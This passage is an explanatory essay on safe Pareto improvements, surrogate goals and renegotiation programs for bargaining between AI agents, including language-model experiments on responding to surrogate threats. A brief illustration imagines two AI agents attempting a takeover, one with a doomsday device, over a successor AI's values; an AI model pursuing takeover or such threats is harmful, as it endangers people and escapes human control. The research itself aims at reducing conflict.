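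This equilibrium holds only if each principal expects the other to submit the matching program. The principals therefore need a shared forecast of each other's instructions, though no longer of how their representatives will play. If Aliceland expects Bobbesia to yield to an unconditional order to play DM, it does better to give that order and expect a payoff of 2, like the player in the Scheduling Game who expects the other to concede.

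## Why beating the default is not yet a reason to choose it

Aliceland's order to play DM, come what may, is neither the default instruction nor the SPI. The proof that the SPI is safe compares it only with the default. Caspar Oesterheld takes up this problem in a post called *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The reasoning with the gap in it runs roughly as follows:

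1. Without an SPI, each principal would tell its representative to play the true game, Γ, as well as it can.
2. Nobody knows how the representatives will play. Let Π stand for their way of playing, a rule that gives an outcome for any game they might face.
3. For every Π that satisfies some weak assumptions, the outcome of a new game, Γˢ, is at least as good for every principal as the outcome of Γ.
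4. The principals should therefore have their representatives play Γˢ.

The conclusion does not follow. The premises show that Γˢ is a better choice than Γ, but a principal could give many other instructions, and one of them might serve it better than either. In DiGiovanni's formal statement of the problem, an SPI guarantees that

for all Π, every principal does at least as well under Π(Γˢ) as under Π(Γ),

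and it does not guarantee that

for all Π and every other game Γ*, every principal does at least as well under Π(Γˢ) as under Π(Γ*).

The method of outcome correspondences usually can't supply the missing comparison either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that a trivial correspondence holds between any two games, which allows any outcome of one to go with any outcome of the other. Unless dominance or an isomorphism links Γˢ to Γ*, we know only this trivial correspondence, and we can't use it to rank the two games.

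Someone choosing between two given games, or a designer comparing two given mechanisms, only needs to know which of the two is better. Oesterheld and Conitzer, for example, imagine someone who can decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or a trivial game that pays each of them $5. But when the players themselves choose, they can write their own instructions, so they have more than two options. Knowing that one option beats the default is then not enough reason to choose it.

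### A third instruction in the Demand Game

Suppose that Aliceland's parliament orders its commission to play DM, and that Bobbesia's commission learns of this. RM now strictly dominates Bobbesia's other actions, so its commission plays RM and Aliceland gets 2, whatever Π is. Under the SPI, Aliceland would get 0, 1 or 2, depending on Π. The order is therefore always at least as good for Aliceland as the SPI, and it is strictly better unless Aliceland's commission would have taken the desert unopposed anyway. The order is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves Bobbesia with 0, but Aliceland's parliament has no reason to mind that.

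But Bobbesia's parliament can give the same order. The table below shows the choice between the three instructions, using the averages from the game's symmetric equilibrium (0.75 each by default and 1 each with the SPI). It assumes that the commissions see each other's orders, and that a country willing to use the SPI plays as it would by default if the other is unwilling.

| | Bobbesia: default | Bobbesia: SPI | Bobbesia: order DM |
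|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland: default | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 2 |
| Aliceland: SPI | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Aliceland: order DM | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

The SPI never does worse than the default, so both parliaments can rule out the default. The remaining payoffs are (1, 1), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (−3, −3), the same ones the commissions faced when they chose between RM and DM. The parliaments have made their commissions' dispute safer, but they now have the same dispute themselves, and each gets −3 if both issue the order. Aliceland has a higher expected payoff from the order than from the SPI if it puts the chance of a matching order below one quarter.

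This doesn't make the order wise. A parliament that thinks a matching order fairly likely should prefer the SPI, but that preference depends on a forecast about Bobbesia, and SPIs were attractive because they were supposed to work without such a forecast.

An SPI that beats the default need not beat the hard order, even if the default is whatever the principal would otherwise have chosen. Principals who assign no probabilities never ranked the default against the order. Principals who do assign them may have ranked the default above the order, but the SPI can change what they expect of each other. Suppose Aliceland thinks that in a world without SPIs, Bobbesia would give the order with probability 30% and otherwise use the default. Aliceland then expects 0.5 from giving the order itself and 0.525 from the default, so it chooses the default. When an SPI becomes available, Bobbesia has a better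 alternative to the order than before, so Aliceland lowers its estimate to 20%, with Bobbesia otherwise using the SPI. Aliceland now expects 1 from the order and 0.8 from the SPI, so it prefers the order, even though the SPI beats the default and the default used to beat the order.

### Deciding about the SPI first

One solution Oesterheld considers is decision factorization, which splits the choice into stages. It grew out of the older idea of a surrogate goal, a new goal given to an agent so that threats target that goal instead of what the agent's principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed such goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, Oesterheld writes that an agent should "first adopt surrogate goals and only then decide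 whether to make other commitments".

In the Demand Game, each parliament would first come to regard a clash between leaders as being as bad as war, and only then consider giving its commission a hard order, which would now be an order to play DL. If one parliament gives the order and the other's commission yields, the payoffs are 2 and 0, as before. If both give it, each actually gets 1, though each feared −3. At the first stage, the parliaments choose only whether to adopt the SPI, and any later hard order counts as part of Π. The order is therefore no longer an alternative to the SPI, and the SPI makes it less dangerous.

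This is a real answer, but it requires more than the original scheme did. The assumption that representatives play isomorphic games alike must now also cover the principals' own commitments. The parliaments must also change their own goals, or hand every later decision to someone whose goals they have changed. In the original scheme, a parliament could just pay its commission to fear a clash, but that parliament still knows that a clash between leaders is really worth 1. It gets 2 or 1 if it orders DL, and 1 or 0 if it leaves its commission free to yield, so it will always give the order. DiGiovanni makes the same point about threats. When an agent sets its demands, it has a stake in the threats it will face if it has already adopted a surrogate goal, but not otherwise.

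The order of the stages also matters to agents that have already made binding commitments. A country that gave its hard order last year can't now decide about the SPI as if it had made no other commitments.

### An improvement on any program

DiGiovanni suggests bridging the gap another way, by looking for a transformation that improves on every program an agent might use, including the hard order. The guarantee of an SPI f covers only the original programs in a space P. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's founding paper, P contains only the pairs (Π, Γ) in which the representatives play the true game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the same P for token games, so the gap affects those too. For example, a driver in Chicken with Concede may prefer the token game to ordinary Chicken but still prefer bolting the steering wheel in place to both.

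DiGiovanni and colleagues let P be an arbitrary space of conditional commitments. As they point out, the founding paper had already noted that principals could secure such improvements with instructions other than altered payoffs. Oesterheld also told DiGiovanni that the definition of an SPI was meant to allow for more general spaces.

With a space this broad, no default has a special status. "Always DM" is one more program in P, and f turns it into something like "always DM, except that if the other side has also transformed its program and we clash, we both send only our leaders". If both countries would have given the hard order, the transformed orders give them 1 each instead of −3. If only one would have given it, the result stays at 2 and 0. If a principal discovers a clever third instruction, the SPI applies to that program too, rather than competing with it, so the principal can learn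 that a safer version of its best program exists without first identifying that program.

That addresses Oesterheld's question of why agents would choose the transformed version of a particular default over alternatives to both the default and its transformed version. DiGiovanni distinguishes this from the question of when an agent prefers, in advance, to transform its program at all. The second question remains open because each agent controls only its own program.

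Whether Aliceland should transform its hard order depends on how it expects Bobbesia to respond. Suppose Aliceland thinks Bobbesia will stand firm against the plain order with probability 10%. The plain order is then worth 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.5. Let h be the probability that Bobbesia stands firm against the transformed order. If Bobbesia takes part in the SPI when it stands firm, the transformed order is worth 2(1 − h) + h, or 2 − h, and Aliceland should use it unless h exceeds 50%. If Bobbesia stands firm and also stays out of the SPI, there is a real war. The transformed order is then worth 2 − 5h, and Aliceland should refuse it if h exceeds 10%. f can be an SPI in either case, because the definition doesn't limit how Bobbesia responds to Aliceland's program.

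The definition also doesn't limit which programs the agents feed into f. DiGiovanni says that restrictions on the original programs have to come from elsewhere, as conditions that a counterpart might impose before taking part. So the default still matters when one asks what an agent would have demanded if there had been no SPI.

### Kovařík's objection

In 2021, Vojtech Kovařík argued that the usual framing of surrogate goals and SPIs is unrealistic because it describes agents who act as if SPIs did not exist until the moment they use one. He illustrates the setting in which an SPI works exactly as intended with a "Surrogate Fairy". The principals have already sent out their representatives and can no longer influence them. A fairy then unexpectedly appears and offers a contract that will replace some bad outcomes with better ones. All the principals should sign, since they can give no other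 instructions.

Real principals would know about the fairy beforehand. The assumptions in Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper ensure that a representative plays the safer game as it would have played the original, but they do not stop a principal from choosing a more aggressive representative because SPIs are in use. Such a choice would be hard to detect, and it need not be deliberate. If stubborn representatives earn more once conflict is less harmful, principals who happen to employ them will prosper, and such representatives will become more common.

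In Kovařík's example, bandits rob caravans. By default they come armed and the caravan gives in. Under the SPI they come unarmed, and the caravan is supposed to respond as if they were armed. The merchant chooses the caravan's instructions, and the bandit leader chooses whether to use the SPI. Payoffs are listed with the merchant's first.

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
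| Caravan has orders to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan has orders to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better with the SPI whatever the caravan's orders are. But once they use it, the merchant gets 9 by ordering resistance and 4 by ordering surrender. In the only equilibrium, the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get −1. The bandits got 3 when no SPI was available, and they would now do better to farm, which Kovařík values at 1. With many merchants and many bandits, merchants do better by ordering resistance once more than half of the bandits come unarmed.

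Few people will feel sorry for the bandits, so Kovařík changes the story to make them rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. Without them, the merchant would lose 1 by travelling and get 0 by staying at home. The rangers leave because they foresee that the merchant will stop paying. The merchant then stays at home, and the payoffs fall from (3, 3) to (0, 1). Each step looks like an improvement to whoever takes it, but both sides end up worse off than if the SPI had never been available.

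Oesterheld replied that the condition is real and well known to people who work on SPIs, but easier to meet than Kovařík suggests. Oesterheld conceded that it would be a problem if someone who planned to hand their affairs to an AI in twenty years made many decisions differently in the meantime because they expected to use surrogate goals. An agent that changes its own goals immediately avoids this problem because the new goals guide everything it does afterwards. A merchant who truly dreaded an unarmed robbery as much as an armed one would see −2 in place of the 9 and order the caravan to give in.

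Oesterheld also described two people who each send a lawyer to settle a dispute and sign a contract to pay the lawyers only according to the payoffs of the safer game. A client could beg the lawyer never to yield, but the lawyer would have good reason to ignore the plea. Clients might still hire fiercer lawyers than usual. Oesterheld doubted that they could easily tell which lawyers were fiercer, but Kovařík suspected that people are better at this than they realise.

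Another respondent proposed a stronger commitment, in which the caravan would work out how often to resist if all robbers came armed, and then apply that policy to unarmed robbers too. Bandits should leave their weapons at home only for caravans that had made this commitment. Kovařík agreed that this would work but did not see how a merchant could make such a commitment, because a world in which nobody had thought of unarmed robbery might differ from the real one so much that it is unclear what the merchant would have done there. DiGiovanni connects the objection with a narrower condition called foreknowledge independence, which requires an agent's demands to be the same as if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not take part.

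## The incentive to demand more when conflict costs less

Economists would call the behaviour of Kovařík's merchants moral hazard. A fully insured driver has less reason to be careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. An SPI works like insurance against failed bargaining. It reduces an agent's loss when its counterpart rejects its demand, so the agent has more reason to risk a high demand. A counterpart that foresees this may refuse to take part.

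Suppose, with invented figures, that A and B have 100 units to divide and A demands a share. B always accepts a demand for 50. B accepts a demand for 80 with probability 0.5, and otherwise they fight and each gets −40. Demanding 80 is therefore worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 40 = 20 to A on average, so A demands 50. If an SPI replaces the fight with an outcome that gives each of them 30, demanding 80 becomes worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 on average, so A demands 80 instead.

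| A's demand | Without the SPI (A, B) | With the SPI (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 80 | 20, −10 | 55, 25 |

The SPI makes neither side worse off in either row, as the definition requires. The harm comes from A's move from the first row to the second, which lowers B's payoff from 50 to 25 and the total from 100 to 80.

If B is sure that A will respond this way, it does better to refuse the SPI and keep its 50. But if A would have demanded 80 even without the SPI, B averages −10 by refusing and 25 by joining. If B assigns probability s to that demand, refusing is worth 50 − 60s on average and joining is worth 25, so B refuses if s is below 5/12. B would therefore refuse even if it saw a 40% chance of facing the high demand, and so a 20% chance of a fight.

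These figures are based on B still accepting a demand for 80 half the time. Under the SPI, B would rather refuse, since the fallback outcome gives it 30 and accepting gives it 20. If B always refused, A would get only 30 from the high demand and would go back to asking for 50. But as with the simulated war, both sides are supposed to bargain as if failure still meant a fight. A can take advantage of B because B follows this rule and A ignores it when choosing its demand.

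### Three conditions on demands

The SPI in this example leaves each agent's demand unchanged. It turns a program that demands 80 into one that still demands 80 but has a milder result if B refuses. However, A chooses a different program to apply it to. DiGiovanni therefore distinguishes the transformation f from the agents' full strategy, which consists of f and the programs p they apply it to. The restrictions that make an SPI acceptable to a counterpart apply to the full strategy.

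Let d(q) stand for the demands that a program q makes. Two hypothetical programs are also needed for each agent i:

- pᵢ(PI) is the program agent i would have chosen if every other agent j had used its original program pⱼ instead of the transformed one.
- pᵢ(FI) is the program agent i would have chosen if it had believed that every other agent j would use pⱼ instead of the transformed one.

The agenda's three conditions are then as follows.

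| Condition | What must hold for every agent i |
|---|---|
| Demand preservation | d(fᵢ(pᵢ)) = d(pᵢ) |
| Participation independence | Demand preservation, and pᵢ = pᵢ(PI) |
| Foreknowledge independence | Demand preservation, and pᵢ = pᵢ(FI) |

Demand preservation means that transforming a program does not change its demands. The badly designed SPI for the Scheduling Game lacks this property because its transformed programs gave way to any untransformed one. The SPI in the example above has it, but A still raised its demand, so demand preservation is not enough to prevent moral hazard.

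The other two conditions also restrict how an agent chooses its original program. Under participation independence, the agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not participated. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had expected its counterpart to refuse. DiGiovanni presents all three conditions as working definitions, and d as not yet fully precise. It is an open question how counterparts would test in practice whether participation encourages higher demands.

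### Why participation independence gives B a reason to join

Suppose A's demand does not depend on whether B joins. If A asks for 50, B gets 50 either way. If A asks for 80, B averages 25 by joining and −10 by refusing. B was willing to refuse only because refusing would have lowered A's demand from 80 to 50, which it no longer does.

The general argument has the same form. Without participation independence, B has to compare joining while A feeds in one program with refusing while A feeds in another, and the SPI guarantee doesn't cover that comparison. With participation independence, A's original program is the same whether or not B joins. As long as A's transformed program treats a refuser just as the original would, B is comparing f(p) with p, and the guarantee applies.

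In a program game, this condition is easy to meet, because the players choose their programs independently and a renegotiation program keeps its original demand. But the condition doesn't protect B from an A that stays out of the SPI and demands more from anyone willing to join. To rule this out, B must also assume something about how such counterparts behave.

### Where the two independence conditions come apart

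An agent can satisfy participation independence and still demand more because SPIs exist. DiGiovanni describes an agent that asks for 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart participates, but would have asked for 50% if it had known that the counterpart would not participate.

A change to the illustration shows how this can happen. B now accepts a demand for 80 with probability 0.7, and the SPI replaces the fight with a fallback worth 0 to each side. If A can divide the 100 units in any way, this fallback is the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), which gives each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. A must commit to a demand before it learns whether B will participate.

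| | B participates | B opts out |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A demands 80 | 56, 14 | 44, 2 |

If A thinks B will participate with probability r, demanding 80 is worth 44 + 12r to A. A therefore demands 80 if it thinks B is more likely than not to participate. Once committed, A makes that demand whatever B does, so participation independence holds. But foreknowledge independence fails. If A had known that B would opt out, it would have demanded 50, because demanding 80 would have been worth only 44.

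Once A has committed to demanding 80, B gets 14 by joining and 2 by refusing, so it should join. But B would have got 50 if A had expected it to refuse. Kovařík's bandits were in the same position. In the first example, B could escape by bargaining harder. Here it has no reason to refuse A's demand more often, because accepting gives it 20 and the fallback gives it 0.

### Whether to insist on foreknowledge independence

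The clearest argument for the more demanding condition is that, without it, an SPI can make conflict with agents that don't use SPIs more likely. In the table, if A wrongly expects B to participate, A demands 80 and they fight with probability 0.3, when otherwise there would have been no fight. A then averages 44 instead of 50, and B averages 2 instead of 50. DiGiovanni argues that developers who build an SPI into their AI won't make conflict with non-users more likely if they keep the AI's demands the same as when it can't rely on the SPI.

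Participation independence also leaves B with a reason to refuse early and openly. If B can convince A in advance that it will opt out, A asks for 50. They then avoid conflict, but B has given up its protection against an A that would have demanded 80 regardless. Foreknowledge independence removes this reason too, because A's demand would no longer depend on what it expected B to do.

B may also have the option of not dealing with A. If that would earn B 20, B would choose it over an average of 14, and A would lose the 50 it used to get. Kovařík's rangers left for the same reason. In such cases it is in A's own interest to meet the condition, provided B can tell that it does.

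However, a counterpart that decides alone may not need the stronger guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in their setting, where agents commit simultaneously, participation independence and certain assumptions about beliefs are enough for each agent to prefer an SPI. B can't influence what A already expects, so B's regret about the missing 36 units gives it no reason to opt out. In the agenda, DiGiovanni writes that some SPI researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but that the precise argument for it is less clear.

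A must also give something up to meet the condition. If A is confident that B will participate, it expects 56 from demanding 80 and 50 from demanding 50, so it must forgo 6. B could try to enforce the condition by joining only if A's demand meets it. If A foresees this, it expects only 44 from demanding 80, so it demands 50 instead. But if A demands 80 anyway, B can carry out its policy only by accepting an average of 2 instead of 14. A would also lose 12, so the two are again testing each other's resolve, this time over the terms of the SPI.

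To enforce this, B would have to know what A would have demanded under a belief that A never held. B may not be able to tell whether A asks for 80 because it relies on the SPI or would have asked for 80 anyway. To check participation independence, B only has to compare how A's program responds to different counterparts, which it can do if it can read the code.

For a single bargain between agents that commit simultaneously, these considerations favour requiring only participation independence. The stronger condition, foreknowledge independence, is easier to justify where agents will also meet many non-users, or where counterparts can walk away or make their refusal known in advance. DiGiovanni treats the choice as a practical matter for AI developers, since foreknowledge independence may require them to plan more carefully which bargaining decisions to leave to which systems.

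### Surrogate goals

Both independence conditions restrain an agent that would gain by demanding more. With a surrogate goal, an agent has little to gain by demanding more, because carrying out a threat still harms the threatener almost as much as it would without one.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob, who can threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make one. Ideally, Alice pays just as often as before. If she refuses and Bob follows through, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive. Such spheres don't otherwise turn up, so the new goal has almost no effect on the rest of her life.

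Baumann calls a change of this kind threatener-friendly if it makes threatening the agent more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes doing so less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it makes no difference. For example, Bob might find it more attractive to threaten to make the sphere than to threaten murder, because making the sphere is legal.

Baumann argues for staying as close to neutral as possible. A hostile change lowers threateners' payoffs, which gives them a reason to punish agents that adopt it. They would target the original goal, because only that could deter Alice while she is still deciding whether to change. A friendly change helps extortionists gain resources and encourages more extortion, which destroys value overall. Baumann admits that the argument against hostility is not decisive, and a firm commitment never to give in might be worthwhile. But an agent could adopt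 the surrogate goal first and consider hostile measures afterwards, so that any retaliation would fall on the surrogate.

Foreknowledge independence builds on threatener-neutrality, as DiGiovanni acknowledges. Both conditions concern whether bargaining is as it would have been without the safer arrangement. Baumann frames this in terms of how much a threat is worth to the threatener, whereas foreknowledge independence is about what each agent demands.

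### Concession equivalence and the cost ratio

An agent can get this protection without changing its goals in any broad sense, because the threatener cares about how the target responds. DiGiovanni, drawing on earlier joint work with Mia Taylor, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Julian Stastny and Jesse Clifton, defines a surrogate threat as a threat to cause an outcome that makes the threatener worse off but does no damage to the target's original goal. The target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for every demand, it is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would make the threatener worse off by α times as much if carried out.

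When α is exactly 1, the two threats cost the threatener the same and work equally well, so it has no reason to prefer either. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of a business rival who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI agent to mind just as much if she burns $100, but she gains nothing by switching to that threat. One remedy is to make the agent slightly less likely to yield to the advertising threat. However, a rival who overlooks the surrogate goal then faces a tougher agent than she would have by default, which makes real advertisements more likely. The other remedy is to set α slightly above 1, so that the surrogate threat is cheaper to carry out and equally effective.

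In the illustration with an acceptance probability of 0.7, suppose the fight is a threat. If B refuses to give up 80 units, A attacks and each side loses 40. B now adopts a concession-equivalent policy with α = 1.01, and the surrogate threat is that A will burn some of its own resources. Threatening to burn 39.6 units is as effective as threatening to attack. Demanding 80 is then worth about 44.1 to A, compared with 44 before, so if A makes the demand, it prefers to threaten burning. But 44.1 is still less than 50, so if A asked for 50 before, it still does.

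If A demands 80, the surrogate goal raises B's average payoff from 2 to 14, exactly as the earlier fallback outcome of 0 did. But the fallback also raised the value of that demand to A by 12 units, which tempted A to ask for more, whereas the surrogate goal raises it by about 0.1. The drawback is that when bargaining fails, A still destroys resources that the fallback would have saved.

This is why DiGiovanni counts a concession-equivalent policy as an SPI, though only an approximate one. The SPI combines the target's policy with the threatener's switch to surrogate threats whenever those are less bad for the threatener to execute. The target adopts its policy by itself, and the threatener has its own reason to switch. Any threats the threatener executes are then less bad for both, and neither has much reason to change its demands. The threatener may demand very slightly more, in proportion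 to the small reduction in what it loses by executing a threat.

### How large the ratio should be

A ratio barely above 1 works only if the threatener is almost certain that the target will respond to both kinds of threat alike. The threatener has reason to doubt this, because the person behind the target loses nothing when someone burns money and so has a motive to let the agent resist. A larger α compensates the threatener for that risk. The following figures continue the illustration, in which B concedes to the threat of an attack with probability 70%.

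| α | Cost to A of carrying out the surrogate threat | Value to A of demanding 80 | Chance of concession below which A returns to threatening an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 39.6 | 44.1 | 69.9% |
| 1.25 | 32 | 46.4 | 67.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 64% |
| 4 | 10 | 53 | 60% |

With α = 1.01, A goes back to threatening an attack if it suspects that B's chance of conceding is lower under the surrogate threat by just over a tenth of a percentage point. With α = 1.25, A tolerates a difference of about two points. But if B makes the surrogate so favorable to A that α exceeds 2, the moral hazard returns, because A does better by demanding 80 with a surrogate threat than by asking for 50. B's average payoff then falls from 50 to 14.

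Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes the same trade-off for private information. A threatener may know better than its target how much it would lose by carrying out each threat. The target may then choose a surrogate goal in the mistaken belief that the threatener would lose less by carrying out a threat against that goal. Making the surrogate goal more favorable to threateners raises the chance of deflecting the threat but weakens the target's bargaining position. Without private information, an infinitesimal concession would be enough to deflect the threat.

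The right surrogate can also change over time. Better mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap, and a shortage might make them prohibitively expensive. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that becomes more or less vulnerable as the original goal does. Burning money suits the advertising example because both threats consist of spending a stated sum.

### Threats that stay on the original goal

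Even a well-calibrated surrogate goal may fail to deflect the threat. Bob might threaten Alice with both death and the sphere to maximize the pressure on her, even if she cares more about the sphere than about death. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as a dislike of spheres that grows with their size. A threatener who wants to make a larger threat can then make a bigger sphere instead of adding the original threat.

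Threats that affect several people cause another problem. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each family member adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat against one person's surrogate goal puts pressure only on that person, while a threat to Alice's life puts pressure on the whole family, so a threatener may prefer to threaten her life. Baumann proposes matching original goals with surrogates so that people with similar original goals also have similar surrogates. Everyone would need to use the same matching, but individuals might gain by departing from it. For instance, someone with an unusual surrogate goal might receive fewer threats.

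The surrogate goal must also be believable. People usually infer what an agent values from what it does. For example, an agent that often acts to avoid death evidently wants to live. But a good surrogate goal has almost no effect on ordinary behaviour, so ordinary behaviour provides almost no evidence of it. An agent could spend resources pursuing the surrogate goal to prove it has the goal, but that would be wasteful. Baumann hopes developers can avoid this dilemma by building AI systems whose goals others can inspect.

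### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents built on language models can respond to surrogate threats as they do to default threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a default threat and a surrogate threat that would be equally bad for the threatener to carry out, and compared how readily the model gave in to each. The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. They also fine-tuned the model to respond to each surrogate threat as it had originally responded to the matching default threat.

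A third method split the task into steps. The model first checked whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as the corresponding default threat in a fresh context, then responded to the rewritten version in another fresh context. In a variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

The three-step method uses separate contexts to prevent moral hazard on the target's side. If a model's context reveals that a threat is a surrogate, the model might resist more because its user faces no real harm. The model that answers is therefore given only an ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, it responds exactly as it would have to the default threat.

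Fine-tuning and one version of the three-step method matched the default responses about equally well, and both did far better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because the model responds as usual to anything it doesn't classify as a surrogate threat. The simple prompt and fine-tuning sometimes caused strong unwanted changes in other situations. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. The agents could only give in or refuse, so richer negotiations would need a further step to translate the response back.

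These results are encouraging for the target's half of the SPI, since they show that an AI agent can come close to concession equivalence without understanding why it should. They don't show whether threateners would switch targets or leave their demands unchanged. Hiding the surrogate from the model also doesn't stop its owner from choosing a more stubborn model, as Kovařík feared principals would. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, raises the possibility that the surrogate goal must come before any other commitment, as in Oesterheld's order.

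## Renegotiation programs: when each agent prefers to take part

A surrogate goal changes what an agent cares about. Agents that can read each other's code can also make failed bargaining less harmful without changing their goals, by adding a clause to the programs they submit. Each program makes the same demands it would have made without the clause, which takes effect only when those demands clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this renegotiation and use it to work out when an agent would choose to take part in an SPI. They want to answer the worry that agents will turn down a Pareto improvement for fear of losing bargaining power.

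### How the clause works

The clause needs a rule for what to do after a clash. This rule is a renegotiation function, rn, which maps each outcome a of the underlying game to an outcome rn(a). No player may get less from rn(a) than from a, and for at least one a, some player must get more. In the Scheduling Game, one such function keeps every outcome in which the players meet and replaces every missed meeting with a meeting at slot 3.

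A renegotiation program combines a renegotiation function with an ordinary program, which serves as its default. Let p₁ and p₂ be the players' ordinary programs, and let R₁ and R₂ be the renegotiation programs built on them. DiGiovanni and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1. When R₁ receives the code of player 2's program, it does the following:

1. It checks whether player 2's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, R₁ returns whatever p₁ returns against that program, and stops.
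2. If so, R₁ runs the two defaults against each other. The result is the default outcome â, made up of the action p₁ returns on reading p₂ and the action p₂ returns on reading p₁.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to â. If rn₁(â) and rn₂(â) are the same outcome, R₁ returns player 1's action in that outcome.
4. If they differ, R₁ returns player 1's action in â.

R₂ follows the same steps, so either both programs renegotiate or neither does. The players may choose different defaults and renegotiation functions, but for the check in step 1, each program must be able to recognise that the other uses the same template.

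Suppose the defaults are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", and both players use the function that turns missed meetings into slot 3. Step 2 gives slot 1 for player 1 and slot 2 for player 2, which is worth (0, 0). The function changes this to a meeting at slot 3, so both programs return slot 3 and the payoffs are (1, 1). If player 2's default had instead been the conceding program, which picks slot 1 against the exact code "always slot 1", step 2 would have produced a meeting at slot 1. The function does not change meetings, so the payoffs would have been (3, 1), the same as without the clause.

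DiGiovanni gives an example with higher stakes. Two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI, and each will attempt a takeover if they can't agree. A's program demands a 50% share no matter what. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. The renegotiation versions of both programs make the same demands, whether or not the other side renegotiates, but propose that after a clash the agents attempt takeover without doomsday devices. The agents still fight because their demands remain incompatible, but the fight is less destructive.

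By Proposition 1 in the paper, adding the clause is an SPI for any renegotiation function that both players share. This is because when R₁ meets R₂, the outcome is rn(â), where â is what p₁ and p₂ would have produced. No player gets less from rn(â) than from â, and some pair of defaults leads to an outcome that the function improves.

### When only one player decides

Proposition 1 compares two renegotiation programs with two ordinary ones. But player 1 can change only its own program, so it has to compare how R₁ and p₁ do against everything player 2 might submit, including programs without the clause and programs with a different renegotiation function. Proposition 2 addresses this comparison for any subjective equilibrium in which some player's program lacks the clause. If the players' beliefs meet a condition given below, that player can replace its program with the renegotiation program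 built on it, using any renegotiation function, and the new programs still form a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs. Under this condition, a player likes some renegotiation program at least as much as whatever program it would otherwise choose.

The condition is the no-punishment assumption, which the paper lists as Assumption 4. Let x₂ be any program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit, and let p₁(x₂) be the action p₁ returns on reading x₂. The assumption concerns cases in which R₁ and x₂ do not renegotiate with each other, either because x₂ has no clause or because the two functions propose different outcomes. It has two parts:

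- **Part 1:** x₂(R₁) = x₂(p₁). Player 2's program responds to player 1's renegotiation program just as it would respond to the default inside it.
- **Part 2:** If x₂ is a renegotiation program R₂ with default p₂, and p₁ is a program that player 1 would choose given its beliefs, then p₁(R₂) = p₁(p₂). Player 1's ordinary program responds to player 2's renegotiation program just as it would respond to the default inside it.

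Player 1 must be certain of this. The equalities have to hold for every x₂ to which it gives any positive probability.

The proof compares R₁ with p₁ against each possible x₂. Suppose first that x₂ has no clause. R₁ then stops at step 1 and returns p₁(x₂), the action p₁ would return. By part 1, x₂ also returns the same action against R₁ as against p₁. The outcome is therefore the same, so the clause does not make player 1 worse off.

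Now suppose that x₂ is a renegotiation program R₂ that proposes a different improvement. R₁ and R₂ both reach step 4 and play the default outcome â, so player 1's action is p₁(p₂) and player 2's is p₂(p₁). If player 1 had submitted p₁ instead, R₂ would have found no clause and returned p₂(p₁), as before. Player 1's action would have been p₁(R₂), which equals p₁(p₂) by part 2, so the outcome is again the same. This case doesn't need part 1, because R₂ by construction plays the same action against R₁ and p₁.

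If the proposals match, R₁ and R₂ play rn(â), which gives player 1 at least as much as â. By part 2, player 1 would also have got â by submitting p₁, so the clause cannot make player 1 worse off. As worded, part 2 covers only programs that don't renegotiate with each other, so this step relies on a slightly broader reading, in which p₁ never distinguishes a renegotiation program from its default.

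Putting the cases together gives

U₁(R₁, x₂) ≥ U₁(p₁, x₂) for every x₂ that player 1 considers possible.

The inequality therefore also holds on average, whatever probabilities player 1 assigns to those programs. Algorithm 1 and the no-punishment assumption together guarantee this for a player that transforms its program alone, which the definition of an SPI does not.

The proof works for any number of players, since each can treat all its counterparts as a single opponent. But every player must have the clause and propose the same outcome. If one player in a group of ten lacks the clause, everyone gets the default outcome.

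### A counterpart that punishes participation

The conceding program, which DiGiovanni and colleagues use to explain how the players miss their meeting, breaks the no-punishment assumption if its code is taken literally. It returns slot 1 only if player 1's code is exactly "always slot 1". The renegotiation version of "always slot 1" contains extra lines, so the conceding program returns slot 2. R₁ finds no clause in player 2's program and returns its default, slot 1. The players choose different slots and get nothing, although "always slot 1" on its own would have given player 1 a payoff of 3.

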